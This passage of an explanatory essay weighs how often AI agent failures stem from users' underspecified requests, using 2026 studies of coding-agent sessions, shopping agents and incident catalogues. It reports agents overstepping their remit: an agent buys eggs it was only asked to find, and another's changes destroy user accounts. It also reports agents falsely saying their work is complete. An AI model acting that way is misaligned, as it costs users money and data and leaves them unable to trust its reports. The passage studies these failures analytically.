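The third premise also fails if the user hasn't decided yet, as with the forty dormant suppliers, because there is no decision to put in the request.

A real purchase shows how the second premise can fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen with his card for about $31. His request left a lot unstated, such as how far away the shop could be, but asking an agent to find eggs doesn't ordinarily mean asking it to buy them.

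### Developers' objections in 20,574 sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues, who had earlier published *Programming by Chat*, studied why developers and coding agents misunderstood each other. They used 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories, dated September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 14,789 came from chat histories that developers had exported with SpecStory and published with their code, and 5,785 came from SWE-chat.

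GPT-5.4 read each session and listed episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had instructed or meant, counting only those where the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected. This gave 29,896 candidates. In a second pass, the model discarded those that the quoted messages didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. Annotators also rated how completely the model had covered 30 sessions, with scores averaging 1.77 out of 2.

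The model then labelled what had gone wrong in each episode and why. It could name two causes but named only one in 94% of episodes.

| Cause | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% | 29.96% | 48.50% |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% | 28.97% | 22.94% |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| Agent acted before checking the project | 11.11% | 11.94% | 9.58% |
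| Agent did more than the developer requested | 9.47% | 10.65% | 7.29% |
| Agent lost track of the earlier conversation | 4.30% | 4.37% | 4.18% |
| Agent's default overrode a stated preference | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

The largest category is a catch-all that the model used when an instruction was clear and no more specific cause, such as lost context, explained why the agent hadn't followed it.

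The user's part looks larger if we count only cases where the agent misunderstood the developer, because an agent that ignores an instruction like "don't touch the database" may have understood it. In 26.95% of the episodes, the agent acted on a wrong idea of what the developer wanted, and 44.10% of those involved an underspecified instruction.

One of them involved a web page of popular memes. The developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent said it would add pagination and make the page scrollable, then built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader moves down. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that they didn't need to do so manually.

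The first and third premises hold here, because adding "with next and previous buttons" would have made the request clear. The second is less certain. Some developers use "pagination" for any method of loading items in batches, including infinite scroll, but others use it only for separate pages. Under the narrower meaning, the agent's work didn't match even the wording of the request. The model labelled the instruction underspecified, but a reader who knows only that meaning might call it short and clear.

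### Editors and the command line

Some developers use an agent inside a code editor, where they can watch the code change, and others give it instructions from the command line. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work that found developers collaborate more closely with the agent in editors and delegate more broadly on the command line. Underspecified instructions made up a smaller share of episodes on the command line than in editors, although gaps in a request might be expected to cause more trouble when the user delegates more.

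This is partly because failures to follow clear instructions took up almost half of the command-line total. That doesn't mean command-line agents were worse at following instructions. Developers had 0.132 episodes per message in editors and 0.051 on the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives a rough comparison per 100 messages:

| Cause | Code editor | Command line |
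|---|---|---|
| Underspecified instruction | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Both problems were therefore less frequent per message on the command line. This may have little to do with how developers wrote their requests, because the two groups also used different agents for different tasks. Command-line sessions also tended to be longer, and the researchers shortened the agent's turns more heavily in the longest sessions, so the model received less of them. This probably had only a modest effect, because when the researchers reran 30 sessions without shortening them, the two sets of episodes overlapped by 82%.

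### An upper limit of about 42%

Episodes with an undetermined cause could also have begun with an omission by the user. If all of them did, underspecified instructions would have played a part in at most 42.21% of episodes, which is the sum of the underspecified (15.36%) and undetermined (26.85%) shares. An episode could have two causes, but this sum counts none twice because the labelling rules allowed no second label alongside "cannot determine". The same calculation gives 47% for editors and 34% for the command line.

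The true figure is probably well below this limit, because many of the undetermined episodes don't look at all like gaps in the request. In one, a developer asked the agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten items were complete, but when the developer tried the feature, it gave an error because a database column was missing. The log doesn't show why the agent was wrong, but the developer had already asked for the necessary check.

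The published percentages imply that at least two fifths of the undetermined episodes involved an agent misreporting the state of its own work. A more detailed request would rarely have made these reports accurate. Excluding these episodes lowers the limit to about 31%.

The 42% limit applies to all breakdowns together. It doesn't apply to misread intent alone, where underspecified instructions already account for 44%.

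### How firm the limit is

The limit depends on how accurate the model's cause labels are. On a sample of 100 episodes, the labels matched the experts' agreed answer 72% of the time. The two experts had agreed on only 65% before discussing their differences. A match had to be exact, so a label that got only one of two causes right counted as a miss. The researchers don't break these errors down by cause, so the errors could have made the underspecified share either too high or too low.

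Two of the published examples suggest that some user omissions are given other labels. In one, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was "showing landscape". The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slide format, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The model labeled this as the agent doing more than the developer requested, which is reasonable, but the developer could also have prevented the mistake by adding "I want to keep it that way".

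In the other, more serious example, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password, and the agent's changes destroyed existing user accounts. The agent then proposed changes that would have deleted them again. The model labelled the whole episode a failure to follow a clear instruction. That label fits the second attempt, but the quoted messages all come from after the first loss, and none shows an earlier ban on recreating the accounts. The developer may have assumed, as anyone would, that the accounts would survive. An agent should preserve them without being told, but the original request may not have said so.

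The 42% limit therefore applies to one label, not to every mistake that a fuller request might have prevented. Still, for omissions to explain half of the episodes, all the undetermined cases would have to be omissions, along with more than one in five of the cases mislabelled as failures to follow a clear instruction. So the study gives little support to the claim that most breakdowns in coding sessions begin with what the user left out, though a sizeable minority probably do.

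The logs also miss corrections that developers made without objecting in the chat, such as clicking "undo" or repairing the code by hand. Tang and colleagues think the logs capture broken instructions and unrequested work more completely than small coding errors, because developers are less likely to complain about small errors. Misread intent could also be under-reported, because a developer who realises that the request was vague has less reason to object than one whose clear instruction the agent ignored, and may just send a better request. The second pass discarded about 2,700 candidate cases of missed intent because they included no quoted objection from the developer. Some of those may have been real misunderstandings that the developer let pass.

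Other users don't notice the mistake. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines a failure as invisible if the user doesn't catch it or react to it, and notes that the user may even thank the AI. Some of these failures could easily begin with something the user left out of the request.

Hindsight probably has the opposite effect, because the model that assigned the causes had read the developer's objection as well as the request. The gap in "could we paginate?" is obvious once we know that the developer wanted page buttons. Most requests to coding agents are just as brief, and the study didn't examine the brief ones that worked. The 15.36% is therefore the share of failures that involved an underspecified request, not the rate at which underspecified requests fail.

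The sample also consists of coding work that developers chose to make public. Private company projects may differ, and finance tasks such as sending out a supplier list almost certainly do.

It is also unclear whether omissions will make up a larger share of failures as agents get better at following instructions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,623 failures that users described on Reddit, mostly in communities about coding or running language models. The share in which agents departed from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026. But in Tang and colleagues' sessions, broken instructions became a larger share of the episodes over much the same period, while the share of misread intent showed no clear trend within either editors or the command line.

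### Attributions outside coding

No study of similar scale appears to have traced the causes of failure in ordinary requests outside coding. The closest is a small experiment with a shopping agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to make requests, such as returning an order, to an agent built on GPT-4o. They then examined 45 failed conversations by hand to decide who was responsible, and did the same for 45 failed conversations in which a language model had played the customer.

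| Source of the failure | Human customer | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| User | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

The 62% measures something different from the coding study and is weaker evidence against the user than it looks. Participants were given written instructions that listed everything to request, and the agent succeeded only if the final records matched a single correct result. Skipping a line was therefore a mistake, whereas a real customer who doesn't mention an exchange may not want one. The figure also includes misunderstandings and incomplete compliance during the conversation, as well as gaps in the opening request. It comes from only 45 conversations and a model from 2024, so it's a poor guide to how often today's users cause failures.

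Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, assigned one main cause to each of 170 failed runs. They attributed a third of 39 failures in the same kind of shopping task, and 19% of 42 failures in handling cloud-computing incidents, to missing information about the user's intent. They found no such cases among the other 89 runs, which included web searches, mathematics and software development, so the total was about 21 runs, or 12%. But the shoppers were simulated and the incident agents were following a troubleshooting guide, so these figures are weak evidence of what people leave out.

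Users and models both contributed to failures in a medical experiment. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which members of the public used a language model to work out what might be wrong with them and how urgent it was. Users gave the models incomplete information, and the models suggested correct answers but did not convey them effectively. The researchers also inspected 30 of the conversations by hand and found misleading or incorrect information from the models (Nature Asia, 2026). The models were chat assistants that gave advice, and neither source gives a count of the failures that began with the user.

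Larger collections of agent failures don't show how often misinterpretation begins with the user, because they classify what the agent did. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 public incidents into 12 types. The most common, with 261 incidents, was an agent going beyond what the user thought they had delegated. None of the types covers incomplete requests. Mittal and colleagues consider underspecified instructions unavoidable when people delegate, but their 23 categories also describe only the agent's conduct. Both studies help show what users experience, but an incident in either one could have begun with something the user left out, and the classification wouldn't record it.

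### Shared causes

A gap in a request leads to a mistake only if the agent fills it incorrectly. In the story of the two Marias, the user could have prevented the mistake by typing "Costa", and the agent could have prevented it by asking before sending, so both the omission and the guess were causes. The coding study likewise counted an instruction as an underspecified cause only if the agent had also filled the gap incorrectly. The 15.36% is therefore the share of episodes in which the request contributed, not the share caused by the user alone.

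The agent bears more of the responsibility for a misinterpretation when it could have looked up the missing information or asked for it. In the 11.11% of episodes where the agent acted before checking the project, the developer may have left out a fact that was in a file. In the tests described earlier, agents could have asked but rarely did. Human clients get some help stating their requirements, and companies that complained of hidden requirements often blamed the people whose job was to collect them.

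However, an agent can't learn everything the user knows by looking and asking. Even army officers often misjudged what their commander wanted. If no file records what the list is for, a more capable model may guess the purpose correctly more often, but only the user can confirm it.

### Who should have prevented it

A cause is something without which the mistake would not have happened. Blame also depends on what someone knew and what we could reasonably expect them to do. A user who has never heard of Maria Lind helps cause the mistake by typing only "Maria", but isn't being careless. But a user who made the same mistake last week and had to apologise to Lind deserves some of the blame.

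The fourth premise matters most here, and the answer depends on the kind of detail the user omits. Suppose 1,000 users send the supplier request, and 20 of them work with two Marias who could be the one meant. If every user spends a minute checking the directory, the total is 1,000 minutes. The total falls to 40 minutes if the agent notices the duplicate names and asks only those 20 users, who each take two minutes to answer.

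The result is the opposite for the purpose of the list. Every user already knows it and could write it down in perhaps 15 seconds, or 250 minutes across all 1,000 users. The agent can't tell which users have an unusual purpose, so it would have to ask everyone, which would take 2,000 minutes. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the agent should check what it can see and the user should state what only they know.

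Blaming the agent usually means blaming the people behind it. Someone decided that it could send bank details without confirming the recipient, and that decision affects every user. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) suggests that people take the developer's role into account, at least when someone points it out. In its experiments, participants gave the user lower ratings when the story included a developer, though the drop was clear only when the AI had a moderate degree of agency. Their ratings of the AI barely changed. People who are asked to choose only between "the user" and "the agent" may therefore blame the user for a decision that the developer made.
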